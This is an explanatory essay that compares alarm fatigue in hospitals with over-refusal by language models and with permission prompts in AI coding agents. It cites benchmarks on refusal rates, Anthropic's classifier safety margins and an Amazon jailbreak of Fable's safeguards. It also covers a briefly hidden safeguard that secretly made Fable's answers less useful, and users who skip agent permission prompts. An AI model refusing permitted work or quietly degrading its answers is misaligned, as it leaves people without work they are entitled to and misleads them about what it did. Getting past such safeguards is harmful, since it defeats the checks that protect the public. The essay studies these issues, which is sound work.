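Nurses can also turn alarms off. In a national survey of more than 1,300 American hospital staff in 2005–06, 78% agreed that nuisance alarms reduce trust and cause caregivers to turn alarms off inappropriately. The same share agreed in 2011, when over 4,000 people took part. In *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms* (Sowan, Tarriela and colleagues, 2015), 38 of the 39 nurses in a heart and transplant unit agreed with the same statement.

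The survey did not cover what respondents did themselves, so the 78% is not the share of staff who disable alarms, though people sometimes cite it that way. The survey also combined two claims in one statement, so someone who distrusted alarms but had rarely seen anyone disable one might still have agreed.

*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* comes closer to measuring behaviour. The researchers recorded how intensive care nurses responded to alarms and classed 61.1% of the responses as ineffective before the nurses received a manual on managing alarms, and 53.1% afterwards. Ineffective responses included late ones as well as silencing, ignoring or deactivating an alarm without investigating the cause, so the figures don't measure how often nurses bypassed alarms.

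Some units have silenced their bedside monitors by policy or habit. *Correlating data from different sensors* says that many have done so without obviously making the monitors less effective. Staff can still see the screens, and a rare missed emergency might not be obvious.

Evidence suggests that missed alarms have killed patients. Drew and colleagues describe a 2010 death at a prestigious American hospital. The monitor raised several low heart rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has also warned of deaths after staff silenced alarms.

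*Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues, 2018) cites an FDA count of 566 alarm-related deaths. "Alarm-related" could also cover broken equipment or an alarm too quiet to hear, so the count is not an estimate of deaths from alarm fatigue. The count may also be too low, because a hospital may never discover that someone ignored or silenced an alarm.

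### Where the 49% to 96% figure comes from

When a doctor enters a prescription, software compares it with the patient's recorded allergies, other drugs and sometimes test results. If the software finds a possible problem, it displays a warning. The doctor can change the order or override the warning, often by choosing a reason from a list. The software logs each override, so researchers can count overrides much more easily than silenced alarms.

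Writers often say that doctors override 49% to 96% of drug safety warnings. The range comes from *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), a review of 17 papers that van der Sijs later reprinted in a thesis with a table of the underlying results. The 49% comes from Abookire's 2000 study and applies to warnings about drugs to which the patient had a definite recorded allergy. It was the lowest rate in that study, which found that overrides rose to 73% over five years. The 96% comes from Weingart's 2003 study and applies to warnings about moderately serious drug interactions.

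The review left some lower figures out of its range. Doctors in one study overrode only 27% of warnings about serious overdoses, which the review mentions as an exception. It also set aside another study's rates of 35% for interactions and 43% for unsuitable drugs, because that study had counted some of these warnings in a separate category. The two ends of the range come from different kinds of warning in different hospitals over 20 years ago, so the range is weak evidence of what a typical doctor does now.

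### When an override is the right decision

Doctors may read a warning and still have good reason to override it, so a high override rate doesn't prove that they have stopped reading. The doctor may know that the patient has taken the combination safely for years, or may plan to watch for side effects because no better drug exists. In Weingart's study, reviewers agreed with the doctor in 95.6% of overrides of valid warnings. Across three studies in the review, patients had adverse events after 2.3% to 6% of overrides. Two of the studies assessed whether these events were preventable. Preventable events followed 0.8% of overrides in one study and none in the other.

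Recent work confirms that most warnings don't call for a change. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025) studied 160 patients at a German university hospital that had already turned off 12 of its software's 19 types of check. Pharmacists checked 647 warnings, nearly all of which the software had classed as severe. They judged 535 (82.7%) to be correct in content, but only 105 of those (16% of all warnings) to be relevant to the patient. For example, a warning that two drugs together can raise potassium levels might be correct but irrelevant because the patient's potassium is normal.

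The software also did not flag many of the problems the pharmacists found. Nearly two-thirds of their 244 interventions did not come from a warning. Some of these problems may have been outside what the software was set up to check, but a doctor who relied on it would still have missed them.

In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) examined 101,492 allergy warnings that an Alabama hospital's system produced in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Only 9.7% of the warnings concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of cases, the patient had received the prescribed drug before.

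Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could safely suppress 52% to 70% of the warnings, assuming the patients concerned tolerated the drug. The lower figure is safer because it counts only warnings for patients who had received the drug after staff recorded the allergy. In the other 18%, patients had received it only before then, and for some of them that earlier dose may have caused the reaction.

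The Alabama data also suggests that prescribers were not weighing each warning. If they had been, they should have overridden more warnings when the patient had already taken the drug, but they overrode 99.0% of those and 98.8% of the rest. The severity of the recorded reaction also made little difference, with prescribers overriding 98.5% of warnings about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of others. Physicians told the researchers informally that they often expect a warning to be false and pick a meaningless reason for overriding it, such as the default option.

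*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* gives a very different result for a rarer warning. This warning appeared when a doctor prescribed certain painkillers to a patient whose genes slow the breakdown of those drugs. Doctors saw it 2,361 times between 2020 and 2024 and overrode it 37% of the time, with no clear rise over the five years. They overrode 60% of the warnings when the patient had taken this type of painkiller before, but only 4% when the patient had not.

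| Warning | Overridden if the patient had taken the drug before | Overridden if not |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy warnings, Alabama | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| Gene-based painkiller warnings | 60% (any drug of the same type) | 4% |

The painkiller figures support the objection that overrides can reflect clinical judgement. The Alabama figures suggest that many overrides there were automatic, though most may still have been correct, since a warning about a related drug doesn't become relevant just because there were no earlier doses. An automatic override does no harm when the warning is wrong, but the doctor may treat a rare valid warning in the same way. Masud and colleagues cite research in which inappropriate overrides carried a sixfold higher risk of harm from the drug. Only one group of doctors seems to have read the warnings, perhaps because of the difference in volume (over 100,000 in a year compared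 with about 500), but the hospitals and drugs also differed.

Override rates are therefore a poor target by themselves. A hospital could lower its rate by deleting useless warnings or by making overrides harder, and only the first would reduce needless interruptions. Comparing override rates for relevant and irrelevant warnings would be a much better way to tell whether doctors are paying attention.

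### Removing or ranking prescription warnings

In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) found that it is difficult to turn off warnings across a whole hospital, even those that doctors nearly always override. Doctors differed in how much they knew about the drugs, and departments differed in how routinely they monitored patients taking them. A warning that is useless to a specialist who checks drug levels every day may be important to a junior doctor on another ward.

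Another approach is to interrupt doctors only for the most serious problems. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital with three levels of alert. The system stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 54.2% of those that triggered a warning and 1% of those that triggered a reminder (517 prescriptions from 52,146 reminders). The rate for mandatory alerts may be high simply because they are hard to get past, so the hospital's choice of which problems trigger them matters a great deal.

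### Trials that reduced monitor alarms

Hospitals can reduce monitor alarms by widening limits, adding delays or muting alarm types that never need treatment. After Drew and colleagues' study, their hospital turned accelerated ventricular rhythm alarms into silent messages, because guidelines recommend no treatment for that rhythm. They expected this to remove over 4,000 audible alarms a month, only about 1% of the total. A hospital would need many such changes to make its units noticeably quieter.

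Delaying alarms could achieve more. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* recorded 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, and 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. Drew and colleagues cite an estimate that lengthening the delay from 5 to 15 seconds could cut such alarms by 70%. But that estimate came from replaying old data, which can't show what happens to patients when the alarm for a real emergency is delayed.

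Shanmugham and colleagues tested patient-specific alarm settings in a simulator, where two groups totaling 30 nurses and nursing assistants looked after mannequins. The monitor raised 18 alarms for the group with default settings and 11 for the group with adjusted settings. The adjustment removed seven alarms that needed no action and kept all eight that did. Participants addressed 68.9% of the alarms at the default settings and 86.7% at the adjusted ones.

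This difference may not reflect a large improvement in attention. The percentages correspond to about 12.4 of 18 alarms and 9.5 of 11. The first group could have addressed all eight important alarms and ignored only unimportant ones, in which case the adjustment did not improve safety. However, participants made fewer errors with the adjusted settings and reported a lower workload.

Changing alarm settings doesn't always satisfy nurses. The unit that Sowan and colleagues surveyed later changed its default settings and trained its staff. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service* compares the answers of 24 nurses before and after the project. Afterwards, almost all still said that nuisance alarms were frequent and caused caregivers to disable them.

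Two reviews differ on how well these programmes work. Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026), in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, link programmes that combine several measures to fewer non-actionable alarms and safer monitoring. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, found that benefits varied and that the evidence did not show combined programmes to be better than single measures. They also found little direct evidence on whether staff watched patients better or whether improvements lasted. Newer studies still tend to measure effects on staff. For instance, Topçu, Sari and colleagues (2026), in *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, set out to test whether a reminder improved the performance and reduced the alarm fatigue of 115 intensive care nurses.

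A recent trial of a different alarm did measure patient outcomes. Hospitals put pressure sensors on the beds or chairs of people who are likely to fall, so that an alarm sounds when they get up. In *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) cite research in which 52% of these alarms were false and nurses outside the room took 65 seconds on average to arrive, by which time a patient may already have fallen.

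A ten-month trial covered 18 wards in Melbourne. Each ward began with its usual practice, then switched at a randomly chosen time to using fewer alarms or none. Staff could still use an alarm if they judged it essential. The share of patients with an alarm fell by 7.6 percentage points on wards told to cut back and by 10.3 points on wards told to stop. On the wards told to stop, patients reported that alarms disturbed their sleep less often.

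Before the trial, hospital representatives voted that the alarms would be worth using only if they prevented at least two falls per 1,000 patient-days. On wards that reduced alarm use, the estimated increase was 0.22 falls per 1,000 patient-days, with an upper confidence limit just under two, so the trial narrowly ruled out an unacceptable increase. On wards told to stop using alarms, the estimated increase was 0.90, with an upper limit of 3.68, so the trial could not rule out an unacceptable increase.

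The threshold was more generous than it sounds, because most patients never had an alarm. The wards that cut back used alarms on about 76 fewer of every 1,000 patient-days. If that caused two extra falls, there would be one extra fall for every 38 days a patient went without an alarm they would otherwise have had. The best estimate is far lower, about one for every 350 such days, and the results are also compatible with no extra falls. A trial that followed only the patients who would normally get an alarm could narrow this range considerably.

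## Language models that refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal, a language model's refusal of a harmless request, is the equivalent of a false alarm. A missed hazard is an answer that helps somebody do serious harm, such as making a weapon or breaking into a company's computers. A doctor can click past a prescription warning, but a chatbot user usually can't override a refusal. The user can reword the request, give up or try another product.

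### Where refusals come from

Some refusals come from the model itself. After a language model learns to predict text, its developer trains it further by showing it good responses and rewarding it for producing similar ones. If the developer rewards it for refusing to help with weapons, it learns to refuse requests that look similar. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used to train its models to judge the user's intent from the prompt, then either comply fully or refuse outright.

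Other refusals come from classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests, answers or both. If a classifier rates a request as too suspicious, the system blocks it, even if the main model would have answered. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a two-step version in Claude Opus 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. A probe reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything it flags to a second check.

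Models and classifiers have to work out what a user wants mainly from the text, and harmless requests often share words with dangerous ones. A programmer who asks how to kill a process only wants to stop a program. Yuan and colleagues asked o3, an older OpenAI model, for the electrical details needed to ignite a firework material from a distance. It answered in full when they phrased this as an engineering problem, but refused when they asked for the same details in a request that began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". The information would have been equally useful to a criminal both times, so at least one response was probably a mistake.

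### Measuring needless refusals

XSTest, the first benchmark devoted to over-refusal, consisted of 250 handwritten safe prompts in ten categories. It showed that models refuse plainly safe requests that superficially resemble unsafe ones (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026, *RefusalBench*). *OR-Bench* (2024) expanded this to 80,000 prompts, including a harder subset of 1,000. It also included 600 toxic prompts, because a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Among the 32 models it tested, safer ones tended to refuse more harmless requests.

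A larger comparison did not find that correlation, so over-refusal may not be a necessary result of making models safer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models harmful and harmless instructions for a robot that looks after patients. On average, the models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions, and 44 of them refused fewer than 10%. Models that carried out fewer harmful instructions did not generally refuse harmless ones more often. Within the safest families of models, however, the more cautious versions tended to refuse more of the harmless instructions. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, refused 33.5% of them.

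Results like these depend heavily on the choice of prompts. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) selected harmless prompts close to the boundary between what models answer and what they refuse. Models refused far more of these than of the prompts in OR-Bench's general pool. In Health-ORSC-Bench, a 2026 benchmark with 31,920 health prompts and 30 models, some models refused up to 80% of the hardest harmless prompts. These rates are for difficult cases, and an ordinary user will get refusals much less often.

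### Equally safe models with very different refusal rates

Weidener and colleagues designed their benchmark to separate the danger of a request from the kind of work it involves. Its 141 prompts about protein design are grouped into 47 sets of three, and the prompts in each set ask for the same task on different proteins. In one set, the task is to design a molecule that binds tightly to a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a bacterial toxin that the US government lists as dangerous. The researchers call these levels of danger benign, borderline and dual-use, which means that the work has both legitimate and harmful applications.

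The researchers gave each prompt to 19 models five times, and a panel of AI judges from other companies classified the answers. They also tested 15 clearly dangerous prompts, which asked for harmful help with no medical or defensive purpose. Eight models refused at least 95% of these. The benchmark's results page, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, adds a ninth, Claude Opus 4.8, which a partly different panel judged later.

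| Model | Clearly dangerous prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 82% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 88% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 77% |
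| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 95% | 91% |

Nine models that refused the same dangerous prompts refused between 3% and 91% of the benign ones, which suggests that a model can refuse dangerous prompts without refusing many harmless ones.

Stricter treatment of ambiguous requests could explain part of that range. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every dual-use prompt, while Grok 4.20 answered nearly a fifth of them, so Sonnet's extra refusals of benign prompts may have come with some added safety. But the researchers gave the dual-use prompts a legitimate research purpose, so refusing them added safety only if a model should refuse such prompts at all.

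The highest over-refusal rates are harder to defend. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 refused more benign prompts than Sonnet did and fewer dual-use ones, so they were worse in both respects on this test. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 44 percentage points more of the benign prompts than Opus 4.5, although both refused every dual-use and clearly dangerous prompt. Much of the over-refusal here therefore comes from the models' poor ability to distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones.

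The test could have missed a benefit of the extra caution, though. Opus 4.5 already had a perfect score on the 15 dangerous prompts, so Opus 4.7 could not score higher. With so few prompts, a model that refuses all of them could still answer up to 18% of similar prompts, at the usual 95% confidence level. The researchers also did not disguise the dangerous prompts, which a real attacker would do.

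LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* introduced a test for AI agents that carry out biology research, and it includes disguised dangerous requests. The company later ran the test on Grok 4.6 and reports that, of all the models it had tested, this one had the best combined score for refusing disguised dangerous tasks and completing routine ones. LatchBio attributes the result mainly to the model's intelligence, not to classifiers that screen its input. This is further evidence that a model can get better at spotting danger without refusing more legitimate work.

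The share of refusals that are justified also depends on what fraction of requests are dangerous, which is unknown. If one protein-design request in 1,000 were dangerous, about one in 31 of Grok 4.20's refusals would be justified at the rates in the table, compared with about one in 770 of Opus 4.7's.

### More than a list of forbidden words

When the protein was human and harmless, the four Claude models in the original biology study refused 10% of requests to predict its structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. These results don't fit a filter that simply looks for the names of dangerous organisms. Weidener and colleagues think Anthropic's safeguards respond to how directly somebody could use the result. However, they didn't test reworded prompts, so they can't rule out that particular words, such as those used in design tasks, caused the refusals.

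Their results also suggest that many of these refusals came from classifiers. Every time a Claude model refused one of the 15 clearly dangerous prompts, the response was a content-filter notice. In the main test, the judges attributed 99.8% of the Claude refusals to a safety policy. A model that weighed each request would probably have given more varied reasons. The researchers therefore treat the results as a measure of Anthropic's whole service, including any filters around the model.

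### Claude Fable 5's wide safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It released Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for both, describes the classifiers added to Fable. These screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of the most advanced AI models, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers.

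Anthropic's apps sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and showed users a notice naming the model that had answered. Programs that connected to Fable directly got a refusal with a reason, unless their developers had set up a fallback. According to the system card, Fable itself rarely refused harmless requests in the areas covered by Anthropic's ordinary usage tests, so the new classifiers were the main source of false alarms.

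Anthropic knew that the model's safeguards would catch harmless requests. In its launch announcement, it called them "stricter than would be ideal". Dianne Penn, one of its heads of product, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

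Anthropic said the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate varied widely between users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later disclosed that the company had intentionally launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked. If biologists accounted for 3% of sessions, the classifiers could have interrupted all of those sessions and the overall figure could still have been below 5%. The figure also includes any dangerous requests that the classifiers were right to stop, so it isn't a false alarm rate.

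Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why the company chose to block requests it knew were probably harmless. Classifiers make mistakes, and people look for jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request to get around the safeguards. Anthropic therefore sets the boundary for blocking some distance from the dangerous requests, so that a user who gets slightly past it reaches only the harmless requests in between. Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin, which it made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

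The margin serves the same purpose as braking early in case the road is slippery. Anthropic's alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while it improved the classifiers. Compared with that delay, the margin put biologists at little disadvantage at first, because a blocked request still went to the best model the company had previously offered the public. But the disadvantage grew with every month that other users had a better model.

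### Limits that users could not see

One of the new safeguards was initially hidden from users. If a request seemed to concern developing the most advanced language models, such as building the infrastructure to train one, Fable still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answer less useful. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the 319-page system card described this and said the user would not be told. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic. It said it was concerned that Fable could help other developers build powerful systems without adequate safeguards.

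Researchers found the passage within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly published models, said it was "appalling" to lose access in such an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led an Anthropic project to build an AI scientist, complained that the restrictions would hinder research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* objected that no clear line separates frontier development from other AI research, including safety research, so the classifier would inevitably flag some people it wasn't meant to target.

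Users who don't notice a hidden safeguard's intervention have no reason to bypass it. But they also won't know to report a false alarm or try another model, and they may rely on an answer that is worse than it looks. Users who learn that such a safeguard exists also have reason to doubt the answers it didn't affect, so the 0.03% figure understates the harm.

Anthropic apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". By 11 June it had updated the system card and was visibly sending these requests to an Opus model, as it did with the others. A spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives as the company refined the classifiers.

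Making a safeguard visible can lead to more false alarms. An attacker who sees a notice knows at once that an attempt has failed, and can keep changing the wording until one version gets through. To withstand this, a classifier has to block more of the harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Anthropic says it charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks. Users pay this charge even when the blocked request was harmless, though it applies only to the biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers, which Anthropic says have its lowest false positive rates.

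This is a reasonable argument for accepting some additional false alarms, but Anthropic hasn't published how many it considers necessary. Without that number, people outside the company can't tell whether the extra protection is worth the interruptions.

### Export controls and the July return

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after its release because of export controls, not over-refusal. On 12 June, the US government imposed controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

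The government was worried that Fable's safeguards had missed a hazard. Amazon researchers had bypassed them and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same, and that this was a borderline case involving only routine defensive work. If Anthropic was right, the bypass reached only the safety margin, not the dangerous capabilities beyond it, which is the situation the margin was meant for.

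Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It admitted that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

This episode shows how a safety margin can keep growing. A margin absorbs small failures only if the developer and the government accept that some will happen. If they treat every request that gets into the margin as a breach, the developer has to defend its outer edge too, and may add another margin outside it. Users then get more false alarms each time somebody finds a minor jailbreak.

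### Fewer interruptions since August

In August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. The company consulted experts and rewrote the rules that define allowed and forbidden content, describing harmless uses in more detail. It then produced new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, Fable sent about 85% fewer biology requests to another model. Fable could now help with most everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology.

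Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. If so, about 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks involved requests that the company now considers safe for Fable to answer, and at most about 15% were necessary by its current standard.

At least part of this improvement seems to come from better discrimination, because Anthropic says the classifier now distinguishes harmless from dual-use questions more finely. But Anthropic's diagram of the change shows the boundary closer to the dangerous requests, so a smaller margin may have contributed too. Outsiders can't separate the two explanations because Anthropic didn't publish how many dangerous requests the old and new classifiers missed.

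Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, came with 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. Anthropic had given the same figure in August, so it probably describes the same improvement. Some users could also expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

Version 5.2, released in November, still has all these classifiers. Anthropic's help page tells users to expect frequent fallbacks on cybersecurity work and does not recommend Fable for professional biology or drug development. Biology and AI-development requests now go to Opus 5, and requests about offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8. The system blocks attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, with no fallback to another model.

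The page also describes two ways a false alarm can affect more than one question. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so text the user didn't write can trigger them. After a fallback, the conversation stays with the Opus model until the user switches back. Even then, the original request may trigger the classifier again because it is still in the conversation. Anthropic says editing the previous message often helps. This is sensible advice for someone with a harmless question, but attackers also reword blocked requests to look for a jailbreak.

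### Partial answers instead of refusals

A model can give a partial answer instead of answering in full or refusing. With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI began using a method it calls safe completions, which is based on whether the answer would be dangerous rather than whether the request looks malicious. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer without the dangerous details, and a refusal with an explanation and suggested alternatives.

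OpenAI then trains the model by trial and error. One AI grader scores each response for safety and another scores it for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and the two scores are multiplied to give the reward. In a made-up example, a detailed but forbidden answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A safe general explanation might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6, so the model would learn to prefer it.

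Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, comparing two models that differed only in their safety training. The model trained with safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe as the other on benign and malicious ones. Its safe answers were also slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts. On malicious prompts, they scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

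The small gain on benign prompts is more relevant to over-refusal than the large gain on malicious ones. The scale gives a bare refusal one point, a refusal with safety advice two, and one with useful alternatives three, so a model can gain a point or two on malicious prompts by refusing more constructively, without refusing less often. OpenAI's own example also shows that the method can make a model stricter. Asked the engineering version of the fireworks question, GPT-5 withheld the details that o3 had given and suggested safety standards and manufacturers' data instead.

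Safe completions have not ended over-refusal at OpenAI. GPT-5.5, a later model, refused 58% of the benign prompts in RefusalBench, though filters outside the model might have caused some of those refusals. The benchmark also counts an answer to a narrower version of the question as a refusal, even though the user may find such an answer useful.

Partial answers also make safety harder to measure, because counting refusals doesn't show whether the partial answers were safe. Nine of the 18 most advanced models in RefusalBench refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts but gave partial help on at least a tenth of them. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 64% of its responses to dual-use prompts were partial answers. Some may have left out everything dangerous, while others may have combined a warning with instructions that an attacker could use.

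### Weaker models and vetted users

Passing a flagged request to an older model, as Fable does, makes a false alarm less disruptive. This matters most in automated research, where one refusal can stop a whole sequence of tasks. But the older model may also refuse. Opus 4.8, which received Fable's flagged requests at launch, refused 57% of the benign protein-design prompts in RefusalBench, so some biologists would have got a refusal instead of a weaker answer.

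Fallbacks also make it difficult to say how good a model is. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out that a score for Fable without its classifiers describes a model the public can't use. A score with them can become outdated whenever Anthropic adjusts the settings. A customer choosing a model for medical work would need a score measured with the classifiers on, and the date it was measured.

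Many false alarms happen because the model lacks information about the user, which developers can get by vetting people before giving them access. The text of a virology question may not show whether a vaccine researcher or a terrorist wrote it, but an employer's records can. Biologists can now apply to use Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* through a Life Sciences Verification Program, and security teams can apply through a Cyber Verification Program. These programmes serve the same purpose as the special operating modes on machine tools.

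OpenAI offers selected institutions a less restricted service through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, and says its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers. It considers an applicant's biosafety and security controls, among other things. An independent researcher or a small laboratory may have trouble meeting such conditions even if their work is harmless. Access programs can also be slow to start. In August, two months after Fable's launch, Anthropic had only just enrolled the first participants in a program giving life scientists access to its strongest models.

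### Do refusals drive users away?

Over-refusal annoys people. LatchBio quotes the bioengineer Patrick Boyle, who said in May 2026 that his daily experience of using advanced AI for bioengineering was "one of frustration". But a frustrated user may keep using a product, particularly if it is excellent for everything else.

The most direct evidence that users leave overcautious models is a remark by Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models. He told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. People who use a routing service have already chosen not to depend on one developer, and Perla's business benefits when customers want alternatives. Users who want to rely less on Claude may also keep using it, and Perla didn't say how many felt this way or what they did about it.

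Anthropic seems to have taken the risk seriously. Axios described the September release, with lower costs and fewer interventions, as an effort to retain customers. But Anthropic had promised in June to reduce false positives, so it might have made the same changes even if no customers had left. Developers could measure the effect by comparing how biologists used Fable before and after the August update, but the evidence above includes no such figures.

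Unlike a machinist who disables a guard and loses its protection, a biologist with harmless intentions doesn't directly make anyone less safe by switching to another model. Losing such users could still reduce safety indirectly. A developer that loses customers to less careful competitors may relax its safeguards, and research on vaccines or software defences may suffer if the people doing it have to use weaker tools.

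People who want to cause harm already have alternatives. In RefusalBench, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused clearly dangerous requests in only one of 75 attempts. They can also get versions of openly published models with the refusals removed. Fable's classifiers therefore protect the public mainly when they block help that those models can't give. Blocking a question that a weaker model would answer just as well does little to stop an attacker, but it still interrupts everyone who asks it for a good reason.

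## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that can act on the user's computer as well as write text. Its tools let it read and edit files, run commands and fetch web pages, so it can work through a programming task in many steps. A mistake may delete files or damage a live database.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally required the user to approve every file write and every command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this rule "purposefully conservative". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that the agent also needed permission to read files outside the folder where it started.

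Under this rule, the agent can't change anything until a person approves, however unpredictable the model is. As with an interlocked door on a milling machine, the trigger is crude. The prompt appears whether the command runs a harmless test or wipes a disk, and one session can produce hundreds of prompts. The user also has to work out what each command would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts show the command rather than its effect on the user's files, and that even short commands can be hard to judge.

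### What users did with the prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). At some point, 62% of users had either used a mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

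Others wrote standing rules that let some commands run without a prompt. As of June, 49.5% of command-line users of Claude Code had done so. Anthropic says that 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules broad enough to have much the same effect. If those percentages are of all command-line users, nearly half had given up most of the protection, or about a quarter if they are only of users with rules.

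Turning prompts off sometimes reduces safety very little. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends it only on an isolated machine, where the agent can't reach anything valuable. Anthropic hasn't said how many of the 25% of sessions ran on such a machine.

The 97% approval rate is also weak evidence of carelessness. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected every dangerous command and no others would approve 99.9%. Users rejected 3%, and many of those commands may have been safe but not what the user wanted.

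Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before starting work. Users reject 39% of these plans, so they are clearly willing to say no to the agent. But a plan contains much more to disagree with than a single command, so we would expect even someone who read both equally carefully to reject plans more often.

Surveys give more direct evidence that people skim. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of being faster.

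In another survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found that 64% of 203 developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%), and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Warning developers about the risks therefore seems unlikely to fix the problem by itself.

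*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports about agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. The paper says these users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

### How many dangerous commands people stopped

These figures don't show how many dangerous commands users approve. To measure that, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on code in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but no dangerous command ran.

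The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, a second AI model that checks the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so the rest of this table can be calculated.

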